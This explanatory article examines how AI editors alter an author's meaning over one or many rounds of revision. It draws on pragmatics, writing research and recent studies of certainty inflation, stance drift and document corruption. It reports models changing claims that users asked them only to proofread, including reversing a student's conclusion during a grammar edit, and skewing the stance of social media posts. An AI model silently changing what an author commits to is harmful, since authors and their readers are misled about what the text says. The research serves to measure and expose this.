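# Preserving an author's intent when an AI repeatedly edits their writing

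## What is an author's intent, and when does an edit change it?

Many people ask an AI system to edit the same draft several times, pasting each new version back in with another request. These systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), programs such as ChatGPT that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text before it. Their edits usually make a draft more fluent, but they can also change its meaning to something the author did not intend. Research on this problem is recent, but it builds on older philosophical accounts of what it is for a speaker to mean something and older studies of what people do when they revise.

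An author's intent is what they want the text to claim, how strongly they want to claim it, the stance they take and the effect they want the text to have. An editor mostly has only the text to work from, but can inspect its commitments. A commitment is anything a sentence binds its author to, including how certain the claim is, how often it holds, how precise it is, how broadly it applies and whether it asserts a cause.

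*Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), an audit of LLM rewrites, gives the example of an AI editor changing "roughly 1.5 percent water" by weight to "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true figure is 1.49 percent, the edit makes a correct statement false. The paper cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that an assertion narrows the possibilities that speaker and audience had left open. "Exactly" rules out more possibilities than "roughly" does, so the edit leaves the author with a stronger claim to defend.

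### The layers of intent

Suppose a resident writes to the town council:

> I think the new bus lane probably shortens most trips, but cyclists tell me they feel less safe, so please ask them before you make it permanent.

An editor could alter this sentence in at least six ways.

| Layer | Edited version | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | "… but cyclists are less safe …" | A report of what cyclists feel became a statement about danger. |
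| Strength of claim | "… the new bus lane shortens trips …" | "Probably" and "most" have gone. |
| Stance | "… so please do not make it permanent." | An undecided writer became an opponent. |
| Emphasis | "Cyclists tell me they feel less safe, so please ask them before you make the new bus lane permanent, but I think it probably shortens most trips." | Every claim survives, but the letter now ends on the lane's benefit. |
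| Voice | "It is my view that the new bus lane probably shortens most trips; cyclists, however, inform me that they feel less safe, and I would request that you consult them before making it permanent." | A neighbour now sounds like an official. |
| Intended effect | "… so it would be nice to hear from them at some point." | The council no longer has to do anything before it decides. |

Stance means the position a text takes on a question (for, against or neutral, and how firmly). Voice means the habits of wording, tone and personal reference that make a text recognisable as its author's. The layers can overlap. For example, the edit to stance also changes what the resident is asking for. But an edit can also change one layer without changing another, which matters to anyone checking it.

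An edit that strengthens a claim is probably the easiest to accept without scrutiny, because it makes the sentence shorter and more confident, and much writing advice recommends both. LLMs make such edits even when asked to preserve meaning. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examined rewrites of scientific and medical text by five families of models, and most of the models were more likely to raise the certainty of the source than to lower it.

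An edit can remove a writer's voice without changing their claims. *The Cost of Perfect English* (2026) examines AI revisions of essays by people writing in a second language. In one essay, a Chinese writer argues that smoking is harmful and that the authorities should ban it. The revision keeps this argument and improves the grammar, but removes the writer's passion, open personal stance and invitation to the reader to join in. Comparing only the claims would miss these changes. Whether the writer lost anything depends on what they wanted. Some second-language writers want to sound like a standard academic article, while others are trying to talk to a reader they have in mind.

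The loss is harder to dismiss in personal narrative. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that LLM rewrites used fewer first-person words, expanded contractions and distanced the narrator from the events. A narrator who was still making sense of the events became one who already understood them. Telling the model to preserve the voice reduced some effects more than others. The density of clauses that narrate events fell by 0.31 standard deviations under generic prompts but by only 0.01 under voice-preserving prompts.

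### Revision that changes meaning and revision that does not

Writing researchers classified edits of this kind decades before anyone could delegate them to a machine. In 1981, Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte published the scheme that later work most often builds on. *Revision* (Guislain, 1988), a survey of the field, reproduces their scheme.

Faigley and Witte classified revisions by whether they add information to the text or remove it. Changes that do neither are surface changes. These include formal corrections, such as spelling and punctuation, and meaning-preserving changes, which paraphrase an idea without altering it. Changes that add or remove information are text-base changes. Text-base changes that would alter a summary of the text belong to the macrostructure, or gist, and the rest belong to the microstructure.

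Paraphrases and text-base changes use the same six operations: adding, deleting, substituting, reordering, splitting one unit into several, and merging several into one. This makes the scheme useful for separating the size of an edit from its effect on meaning. A writer can reorder a whole paragraph without changing anything of substance, yet reverse a claim by deleting the word "not".

In the letter to the council, the scheme plainly counts "Please do not make it permanent" as a macrostructure change. It handles "shortens trips" less well. A one-line summary of the letter would probably read the same before and after that edit, so the loss of "probably" and "most" counts as a minor change at best. Worse, Faigley and Witte list modality, the grammar of possibility and necessity that words like "may" and "will" carry, among the formal changes, next to spelling. That does little harm for describing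 how students revise their own essays, but it is a poor fit for an outside editor who turns "may reduce the risk" into "will reduce the risk".

A stricter test is whether an edit changes what the text commits its author to. By this test, replacing "may" with "will" changes the meaning, however small the edit looks. Making the resident's letter sound official does not, though it may still go against what the resident wanted.

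A change of meaning is not a fault in itself. Faigley and Witte compared six inexperienced student writers, six advanced students and six expert adults, and the inexperienced students made mostly surface changes. When the experts revised the inexperienced students' essays, they made more changes to the macrostructure. Six people per group is thin evidence, but the result fits what most people know of good editors. Skilled revisers work on the meaning, including the meaning of other people's texts. The issue is who decides, which is why professional copyeditors query the author when they suspect a sentence has another meaning.

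### What a writer means and what the words mean

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a sentence means from what a speaker means by uttering it. The handbook chapter *Saying, meaning, and implicating* calls this perhaps the most basic distinction in pragmatics, the study of language in use. For Grice, what a speaker means depends roughly on what they intend the audience to believe as a result of recognising that intention.

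The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "He has not been convicted of a crime yet". The words mean only that he has had no conviction so far, but in many settings a listener would also gather that he is guilty and will be convicted. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way, beyond what the words mean, conversational implicature. One sign of it is that the speaker can cancel it without contradiction, by adding "I do not mean to imply that he has done anything". If an editor shortens the sentence to "He has no criminal convictions", it states the same fact but no longer suggests guilt. If the author meant to suggest guilt, the edit removes the point of the sentence; otherwise, it removes a possibly libelous suggestion the author didn't intend.

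Preserving a sentence's literal meaning can also go against the author's intent. The baseball player Yogi Berra once said that Texas has a lot of "electrical votes", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature* uses as an example of someone meaning something other than what he said. To express what Berra meant, an editor would have to change the sentence's literal meaning by replacing "electrical" with "electoral".

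The Berra correction and the "exactly 1.5 percent" edit look much the same, since in both the editor swaps one word for another that seems more correct. They differ because of a fact about the author. Anybody can guess that fact in Berra's case, but for the water content, only someone who knows how the author took the measurement can.

### Intent that forms during writing

Unlike the speaker in Grice's account, writers often don't know what they are trying to get across, or don't know yet. *Writing as Problem Solving* (Hayes and Flower, 1980) used protocol analysis, the study of transcripts of people thinking aloud as they write. One of the main features it lists is that writers may modify their goals as a result of writing. Hayes and Flower's process model from the same year covered the other listed features but left this one out.

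In the better-known model that Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1981, writers plan, put ideas into words and review, and any of these activities can interrupt the others. Guislain points out that writers in this model may revise the plan as well as the text. *The process of writing* (2026), a recent restatement of the theory, describes an experience academic writers will recognise, in which they sit down to draft a section they thought they had planned and find that they do not know what they think.

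Other researchers of the period also held that a writer's intention can change during revision. Nancy Sommers compared student writers with experienced ones in 1980 and found that the students treated their meaning as finished before they began revising, so that only the wording needed work, while the experienced writers used revision to find their argument. A year later she defined revision as making a text fit "a writer's changing intentions". Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter described a cycle in which the writer compares the text with the intention, diagnoses any mismatch and then acts on it. The writer can resolve a mismatch by changing the intention instead of the text.

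Preserving intent is difficult mainly because an author's intent can change during revision. Someone who asks an editor to "improve this but keep my meaning" treats the meaning as settled, much as Sommers's students did. But the resident might realise they are against the lane after all when they reread the letter and think again about those conversations with cyclists. An editor that preserved the first draft's neutrality would then be working against the author. Any comparison therefore needs a baseline text, such as the first draft or the last version the author approved.

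An edit revises an author's intent when the author makes it themselves, or when they see how an AI's sentence differs from their own and prefer it. If the author doesn't notice the difference, their intent stays the same and the text moves away from it. The same words can therefore reflect a revised intent or depart from the original one, depending on whether the author knowingly adopted them. One could argue that there is no intent to preserve, because if people discover their views by writing, an author who accepts an AI's sentence has discovered a view with some help, but this holds only when the author noticed the change and preferred it.

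However, writers can accept a change more or less knowingly. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece on social media with an AI assistant, showing each person a replay of their session. They also analysed logs of 1,291 such sessions. The assistant suggested a continuation whenever the writer paused, typically for about two seconds. Writers often began judging the suggestion before they had finished their own thought, then elaborated on the idea it contained. They saw every suggestion, could delete any of it and felt in full control, but they did not notice its influence on them. The experimenters had set the assistant to favour one side, and it completed sentences rather than editing finished drafts. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a click on "accept" as proof that the author has adopted what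 the sentence now claims.

### How a language model edits

A language model can edit a draft by regenerating it. Given the draft and an instruction, the model writes the whole text out again, so even the sentences that nobody wanted to change are new output that it has to copy correctly. With targeted replacement, the model instead specifies a change to a particular span, and ordinary software applies it, leaving the rest of the file as it was. *HyperEdit* (2025) reserves the word "editing" for minimal, targeted modification of this kind, although much of what users call editing is regeneration.

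To use invented numbers, suppose a model changes the meaning of one in every hundred sentences it writes, each independently. If it regenerates a 100-sentence essay, the chance that at least one sentence changes meaning is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. If it rewrites only the five sentences that needed work, the chance is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 5 percent. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but regeneration puts every sentence at risk. It also lets the model reword neighbouring sentences to agree with an altered claim, a case that *Same Change, Different Meaning* singles out. The altered claim then doesn't clash with the text around it, so the change is harder to notice.

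The argument for targeted replacement is therefore good in theory, and *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) relies on it. The paper describes a system that brings text to a chosen reading level by making only bounded replacements and discarding any that fail a fidelity check. The experimental evidence is more mixed. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) trained pairs of small models on the same editing examples. One model in each pair rewrote the whole text, while the other moved a cursor through the draft, deleting and inserting. The cursor model did better on a standard editing score, which credits an editor for the words it rightly keeps, adds and deletes, and it needed a third of the steps. Yet the rewriting model was better at correcting grammar and, surprisingly, at leaving correct text alone. These models have at most 300 million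 parameters, tiny by current standards, so the result may not carry over to the systems people use. But it does show that a model able to leave a sentence untouched may still change it unnecessarily.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, so that they could make precise changes to working documents such as account ledgers. All four damaged the documents more with the tools than without them, by an average of 6 percentage points after 20 edits. This was partly because the models tended to write out files instead of running code that would change only the relevant part. The tool setup was basic, and a better one might reverse the result.

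Users have some influence over which kind of edit they get, often without knowing it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024), the company trained the original model behind canvas, a document editor inside ChatGPT, to make targeted edits when the user selects a passage and otherwise to favour rewrites. That model is no longer in use, but OpenAI's *Canvas* (2025), a guide updated in May 2026, still tells users that they can highlight passages for suggestions. Requesting a lighter edit is not a reliable substitute for selecting a passage. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) reports that LLMs asked simply to correct grammar, with no limit on the edits, routinely over-correct and mix necessary corrections with matters of taste.

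Researchers often use the distance between two drafts' sentence embeddings as a rough estimate of how much an edit has changed the content. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and texts on similar subjects get similar numbers.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) used embeddings to compare people's own revisions of their essays with an LLM's revisions of the same essays. The human revisions moved short distances in various directions, while the LLM's moved further and mostly in the same direction, even when it was told to make minimal edits. A large shift is a reason to check the text closely, but a small one gives only limited reassurance, because two drafts can have similar embeddings and still differ on an important detail. For this reason, Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each type of document, so that a recipe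 would lose marks if its 200 grams of butter had become 800.

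## How much does one AI edit change what a text says?

How much one AI edit changes what a text says depends largely on what the user asks for. In the experiments so far, requests to fix the grammar changed a text only slightly, while requests to rewrite it changed it several times as much. But one of the clearest reported cases of an edit reversing a claim came from a request to fix grammar.

That example and much of the other evidence come from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, the comparison of human and AI revisions introduced in the previous section.

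### The same drafts, revised by students and by models

The comparison uses ArgRewrite-v2, a public collection of essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars in the style of a local newspaper opinion article. An expert commented on anything from word choice to claims, evidence and reasoning, and the student then revised the draft. The collection shows how authors revised their own writing with expert advice and without AI.

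The researchers gave the first drafts to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and used five instructions. The models also received the expert's comments in the main experiment, but not in the one reported in an appendix.

| Label in the paper | What the prompt told the model to do |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite it and keep to a similar word count |
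| Grammar | Revise it for grammar |
| Completion | Finish the essay from its first paragraph |
| Expansion | Expand on its ideas with more detail and depth |

Even in the students' heavier revisions, the frequency of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5 percent. Under the general instruction, the models used 40 to 60 percent fewer pronouns than the draft and 57 to 90 percent more adjectives. They also replaced much more of the vocabulary than the students did. On a measure where 0 means that two texts use the same words equally often, the students' revisions mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, the mildest of the three models, averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's essays scored above 0.7.

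The models also added emotional language. The researchers counted words that a standard dictionary associates with particular emotions. The models raised positive words by 37 to 54 percent and negative words by 24 to 38 percent, while the students' revisions again changed the counts by less than 5 percent in most categories. Because the models also removed pronouns such as "I" and "we", an essay can become more emotional while showing less clearly whose emotions they are.

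Deleting "I think" can turn an opinion into a statement of fact, but none of these counts shows that a claim changed. Finding out what happened to the claims requires reading the essays.

### A grammar edit that reversed a claim

One student ended a piece by predicting a tense transition to self-driving cars and doubting that America was ready for it. While editing for grammar, Claude Haiku made at least four substantive changes in two sentences.

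| Student's draft | Edit for grammar | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | The comparison now runs the other way. |
| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | A tentative conclusion became a firm one. |
| The transition "would cause lingering tension" | The tension would "last until production costs are reduced" | The text now predicts what will end the tension. |
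| No condition | "until we can implement them efficiently" | A doubt about adopting the cars became a delay. |

The first change is the most serious. The student claims that the benefits are no greater than the drawbacks, and the edit reverses this so that the drawbacks are no greater than the benefits. Both can be true only if the two are equal, which is clearly not what the student meant. Each version gives its comparison as the reason America is not ready. That makes sense in the draft, but in the edit the reason counts against the conclusion.

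The new ending, about waiting "to truly reap their advantages", makes this harder to notice. A reader can make sense of the sentence by assuming that self-driving cars are a good idea that has arrived too early, which the student never said.

The original sentences had no grammatical errors, so a proofreader could have left them alone. The model may have reversed "perks" and "cons" while replacing them with more formal words. The material about production costs and efficient implementation may have come from the expert's comments, but it's very unlikely that a comment asked for the reversal.

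*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* describes changed conclusions as frequent, but it bases this on a qualitative reading of the essays, and an example chosen as an illustration can't show how often such changes occur. The sample essays in the appendix suggest that an edit may more typically change how firmly an essay takes a position than reverse that position.

One of those essays opposes self-driving cars. The student concluded that they "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help", and left the closing paragraph untouched when revising. That paragraph has one obvious slip, "time and energy is", but GPT-5 mini's grammar edit rewrote all of it. In the edited version, the cars were "likely" to be a hindrance "in the near term", and cautious testing should continue. In the version labelled minimal, they "present serious trade-offs". Neither edit reversed the student's position,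 but the student now sounds like someone who wants the technology to proceed carefully, not someone who opposes it.

Another student supported the cars and wrote that, because of them, traffic incidents "could eventually cease". The grammar edit changed this to say that the cars could "substantially reduce the number and severity of crashes". It also changed "upwards of 33,000" deaths a year to "roughly 33,000", which turns a minimum into an estimate. These edits changed the student's claims, though a teacher might well prefer the new ones because they are easier to defend. When revising by hand, the student kept the bolder prediction.

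The researchers interpret the models' common direction as a move towards supporting self-driving cars. These two essays fit that only partly, since the opponent's and the supporter's both ended up closer to a qualified middle position. Two essays are too few to settle the question, and the embedding charts can't settle it either, because their arrows show that many texts moved the same way but not what they moved towards.

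### How much of the shift came from the feedback

A model given the instruction "Revise this essay for grammar" along with an expert's complaints about weak evidence has two conflicting tasks. If it adds evidence, it is following one part of the prompt. This is a problem for the paper's claim that models change the meaning even when users ask only for grammar edits.

The researchers also ran the instructions without the comments, and the results in the appendix allow a rough check. As measured by one embedding model, grammar edits made without the comments moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013. Removing the comments reduced the movement from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. So roughly two-thirds or more of the movement in those "grammar" edits disappeared when the models had only the grammar instruction.

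The students' revisions aren't a fair benchmark, because the students were also responding to comments on content. A human proofreader's corrections of the same drafts would help show whether 0.01 is a large change for a grammar edit, but the experiment didn't include any.

The description of the "minimal" edits also needs correcting. The paper's main text and the previous section both describe this condition as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt in the appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits only the essay's length. A model could replace every sentence and still follow that prompt, so the large shifts under this label can't show that models ignore a request for restraint.

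The wording of a request strongly affects how much the text changes. With a second embedding model, and without expert comments, the grammar prompt moved GPT-5 mini's essays by 0.051 and the rewriting prompt moved them by 0.240. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.039 and 0.347, a ninefold difference. A person who types "rewrite this" when they only want their commas fixed is asking for a much bigger change than they probably realise.

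Embedding distances also mix style with meaning. If an essay loses its pronouns and half its vocabulary, its embedding will change even if every claim stays the same, so these distances are better for comparing requests than for measuring how much an edit damages meaning.

The most reliable comparison is the general revision with comments, because students and models started from the same draft and had the same advice. The models changed the draft far more than the students did. Even here, some of the gap may reflect effort, since a student can ignore half the comments while a model tries to act on all of them. The comparison is also limited to three small models from 2025 or earlier.

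### When the model writes most of the essay

For a second study, the researchers recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. They classed 28 of the 55 as using the model lightly or not at all, because these participants estimated that it had produced less than 40 percent of their text and their chat logs supported this. The other 27 had relied on it heavily.

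A larger model, GPT-4o, classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among the heavy users than among the people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30 percent of the essays written alone had been neutral (an invented figure), about 51 percent of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with their essays as everyone else.

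The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, so this comparison could reflect existing differences between them. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write for them, and might have written a neutral essay anyway.

Randomisation protects only the comparison between all 55 people with access and all 45 without. The light users plausibly wrote neutral essays at the same rate as the people writing alone, since the two groups' essays looked similar in other respects. If so, the increase across everyone with access would be about 34 percent, which is half the headline figure and harder to tell from chance in groups of this size. The evidence for the headline figure is itself moderate. The paper gives its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if heavy use had no effect,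 as 0.017 in one place and as below 0.036 in another.

The trial also has limited relevance to editing, because the heavy users mostly had the model produce the text, and a model can't preserve an opinion it was never given. The result applies more to people who ask for an essay and then tidy it up than to people who bring a finished draft. The same limitation applies to the paper's third study, which found that conference peer reviews written by LLMs put less weight on clarity than reviews written by people.

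### Certainty in scientific and medical text

Essays about self-driving cars leave a lot of room for interpretation, but studies of certainty check only whether a rewritten claim sounds as sure as the original. In *Epistemic erosion*, Nnamdi and colleagues (2026) treat the loss of information about certainty as a type of error separate from invented facts. *Same Change, Different Meaning* cites their work as evidence that LLM summaries and rewrites can shift certainty in clinical, legal and scientific text.

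*From 'May' to 'Is'* gives the most detailed figures. Five models rewrote 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each rewrite with its source, without knowing which was which, and decided whether one sounded more certain. When the models simply paraphrased the scientific findings, they changed the certainty of 37.5 to 64 percent of them. For radiology sentences, the range was 24 to 38 percent.

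The effect of an edit depends on how certain the sentence was to begin with. Four of the five models made tentative scientific sentences more certain in 50 to 75 percent of cases, and made confident ones less certain in 20 to 50 percent. The bold claims in the two student essays were softened in much the same way. Some movement towards the middle is unavoidable, because a very tentative sentence has more room to rise than to fall. But that alone should make the two effects about equal, and the push towards certainty is larger.

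These percentages are less clear-cut than ordinary error rates because they include slight shifts, and people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. When 129 people rated a sample of 240 pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge model tracked the average human rating better than a typical individual did, so it is reasonable to use it for comparing models, though a particular author might disagree with many of its ratings.

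To see whether better models make fewer of these changes, the researchers tested several sizes of model from three companies on two tasks. The table shows how often the models raised or lowered the certainty of the text.

| Model | Scientific finding rewritten as news | Radiology sentence paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 19.0% |
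| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 18.6% |

Larger Claude models did better at news, but hardly better at radiology. The largest GPT model did worse than the middle one on both tasks, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. The figures in the news column are also higher than an author should expect from an ordinary edit, because the models had to imitate *The New York Times*, and journalists drop qualifications too. By the same measure, human-written news stories about these findings differed from the source in 23.9 percent of cases, although those journalists worked under different conditions.

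GPT-5.4 mini has the lowest score in both columns of the table, but it was also the judge. The researchers checked for favouritism with an older type of classifier, which ranked the three GPT models in the same order. That is somewhat reassuring, but elsewhere in the paper the researchers reject such classifiers as poor at detecting subtle changes in certainty.

Rates were lower in longer texts. When the five original models summarised 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims that the judge could match to the source. In full radiology reports, the rate was 2 to 5 percent per sentence. At 20 percent, an abstract with ten claims would still have two altered. The researchers haven't validated this measure for longer texts against human ratings.

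Telling the model to be careful helps to a degree. When the researchers instructed it to keep the meaning, avoid unsupported content and leave the certainty alone, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent. The bias towards certainty nearly vanished, but mostly because the remaining errors were about as likely to weaken a claim as to strengthen it. Such errors would roughly balance out across thousands of rewrites, but an author with a single text could still find its claims made stronger or weaker.

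A newer model had similar trouble with a stricter prompt. In the experiments for *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Gemma 4 31B had to reword the text around a fixed sentence while keeping every factual claim and qualification. A review of 24 of these rewrites found a possible change of meaning outside the fixed sentence in 20. The sample is small, and some of those 20 may not have changed the meaning. None of these studies tested the flagship models of late 2026, which may do better.

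Readers can still prefer the edited text. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared human-written passages from research papers on language technology with LLM-improved versions. The LLM-modified text tended to have longer, more complex words and a less varied vocabulary, but in a pilot study, 20 experts in the field rated the improved versions as more understandable and more exciting overall. This is a substantial benefit for researchers whose English is hard for readers to follow.

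But the experts rated the experience of reading, and a passage can become easier to read because it has lost its qualifications. Ratings like these can't show whether an edit explained a claim better or replaced it with a simpler one.

### Stance in social media posts

Stance is easier to measure in short posts on contested topics, because the side a post takes may be nearly all of its meaning. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked models to improve human-written posts while preserving their voice and meaning. The task resembles a feature that LinkedIn offered for more than two years. In *AI writing tools don’t always preserve meaning*, Price (2026) describes the study as testing four open models, three of which consistently shifted posts in one direction. The current version of the paper covers nine models, including the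 proprietary GPT-5.6 Luna.

The posts came from Twitter and concerned abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The researchers scored each post from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour) by comparing its embedding with the average embeddings of posts that people had labelled as for or against. They subtracted the original post's score from the edited version's. The main analysis left out edits that reversed a post's stance, since a user would be unlikely to publish them, but including them gave similar results.

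All the models showed directional biases, although a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear effect. Gemma 3 12B, which the paper examines most closely, made posts more favourable to their subject on every topic except atheism. The topics include both Clinton and Trump, so this looks more like a general tendency towards positive language than a partisan bias. It also fits the increase in positive words in the student essays.

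If enthusiastic wording alone moves a post's embedding closer to the "in favour" average, the score will record a change of stance where the author would see only a change of tone. When the researchers told a model to adopt a more conservative viewpoint, its bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed. This check shows that the scores respond to stance, but it doesn't rule out that they also respond to tone.

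The models' own opinions explain part of the pattern. Models that expressed a more favourable opinion of a topic when asked directly also tended to push posts further in its favour, with a correlation of 0.41. Atheism was again the exception, because the models spoke well of it when asked but still edited posts against it. A model's stated views are therefore an unreliable predictor of how its edits will change the views in someone else's text.

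A small shift in one post might not bother its author. Tsirtsis and colleagues are more concerned with what happens when the same system edits everyone's posts, and they adapt a standard model of how opinions spread through a network. At each step, a person's opinion is a weighted average of the opinion they started with and the edited opinions they read:

*x<sub>i</sub>*(*t* + 1) = *λ<sub>i</sub>* *x<sub>i</sub>*(0) + (1 − *λ<sub>i</sub>*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *W<sub>ij</sub>* *f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*(*t*))

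Here *λ<sub>i</sub>* is how stubborn person *i* is, *W<sub>ij</sub>* is how much they listen to person *j*, and *f* is what the AI does to an opinion when it edits a post. In the simplest case, *f* moves every opinion the same fraction of the way towards a single point.

As an invented example, suppose everyone's opinion starts at 0.5, everyone gives that starting opinion a weight of 0.1, and an AI editor moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.8. A single edit takes a post from 0.5 to 0.53. Readers then adjust their opinions to the edited posts and write new posts, which the AI also edits. Opinions settle where *x* = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9*x* + 0.08), or at about 0.64, so the total shift is nearly five times that of the single edit.

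The result depends heavily on how easily people change their minds. If they give their starting opinion a weight of 0.5 instead, opinions settle at about 0.53, which is no further than one edit would move a single post.

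## What happens to meaning over many rounds of editing?

An author who sends a draft through an AI editor several times will usually compare each new version only with the one before it, if at all. Each comparison can look fine even when the last version differs greatly from the first. Suppose the resident with the bus lane asks for three rounds of polish, and a careful reader scores how sure each version sounds, from 0 to 100. The scores are invented.

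| Draft | Wording | Certainty | Change from previous draft | Change from first draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | "probably shortens most trips" | 70 | – | – |
| Round 1 | "very likely shortens most trips" | 78 | 8 | 8 |
| Round 2 | "almost certainly shortens most trips" | 86 | 8 | 16 |
| Round 3 | "shortens most trips" | 94 | 8 | 24 |

If the resident accepts a change in certainty of up to 10 points, comparing each draft with the previous one finds no change over that limit in any of the three rounds, but comparing each draft with the first one finds a change over the limit at round 2.

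Per-round change is the difference between a draft and the one just before it. Cumulative change is the difference between a draft and a fixed earlier text, and cumulative change in meaning is called semantic drift. If *T<sub>n</sub>* is the draft after *n* rounds and *d* measures the difference between two texts, per-round change is *d*(*T*<sub>*n*−1</sub>, *T<sub>n</sub>*) and cumulative change is *d*(*T*<sub>0</sub>, *T<sub>n</sub>*). On any ordinary measure of distance, cumulative change can be anything from zero to the sum of the per-round changes, so an author who knows how much each round changed still doesn't know how much the text has changed overall.

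How far the meaning drifts depends on whether the edits push it in the same direction. Suppose each of nine edits changes how certain a claim sounds by 3 points. If they all make it sound more certain, it ends 27 points higher. If each edit is equally likely to raise or lower the certainty, it typically ends about 9 points from where it started, because the typical distance grows only with the square root of the number of edits. AI edits may follow the first pattern, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that they moved different students' essays in much the same direction. But those were single edits, and a model might have less to change the second time.

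### Which earlier draft to compare with

The previous draft is the easiest baseline to compare an edit against, but it is the worst for catching drift because it changes every round. The last version the author approved may be safer, but not if the author approves every round after a quick read, since it is then the same as the previous draft.

The first draft doesn't change, so comparing later versions with it reveals drift that the other baselines miss. The comparison also flags every change the author made on purpose. If the resident learns that the lane only helps on weekdays and adds this to the letter, every later round will produce a warning that the claim has narrowed. Most people would stop reading the warnings after a few like this.

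One compromise is to keep a separate baseline for each sentence. When the resident rewrites a sentence, the new wording becomes that sentence's baseline. An AI's wording would become the baseline only if the resident had seen it beside the old wording and chosen it. This takes more bookkeeping than most people will do by hand, but software could do it easily.

### Twenty edits to a working document

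DELEGATE-52, the largest experiment on cumulative change, uses the original document as its baseline throughout. Laban and colleagues built this benchmark to see what happens when people hand a long series of edits to an AI without checking the results. It covers 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation, with 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks.

Judging a long series of edits would normally require someone to write out the correct result of each one. The researchers avoided this by pairing each edit with another that undoes it. In one task, the model splits a nonprofit's accounts into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one list in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original accounts, so anything missing or different is an error.

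Ten of these round trips make a chain of 20 interactions. The reconstruction score after *k* interactions is

RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*<sub>*k*/2</sub>)

where *s* is the original document, *ŝ*<sub>*k*/2</sub> is the version that comes back after *k*/2 round trips, and sim is the scoring program for that type of document. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 percent of the score and the tips for 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms costs nothing. General-purpose similarity measures agreed only moderately with these tailored scores.

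A model could get a perfect score by returning every document unchanged. As a check, GPT-5.4 classified 12,409 individual edits and judged that the models had attempted at least part of the task in 94 percent of them, and only part of it in about one in six. Partial edits are easier to undo, so the scores are probably a little too high.

The researchers tested 19 models. This table shows six of them, with scores as percentages.

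| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

By the end, the top three models had lost about 25 percent on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50 percent. The researchers counted a model as ready for a field if it still scored at least 98 percent after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for 11 of the 52 fields, and Python programming was the only field where most of the models were ready.

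### What the average loss hides

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8 percent after its first round trip. If every round trip had kept the same share of what was left, 72 percent would have remained after ten (0.968<sup>10</sup>). The model actually kept 80.9 percent, so the loss slowed down. The score fell by only 0.3 points over the last four interactions.

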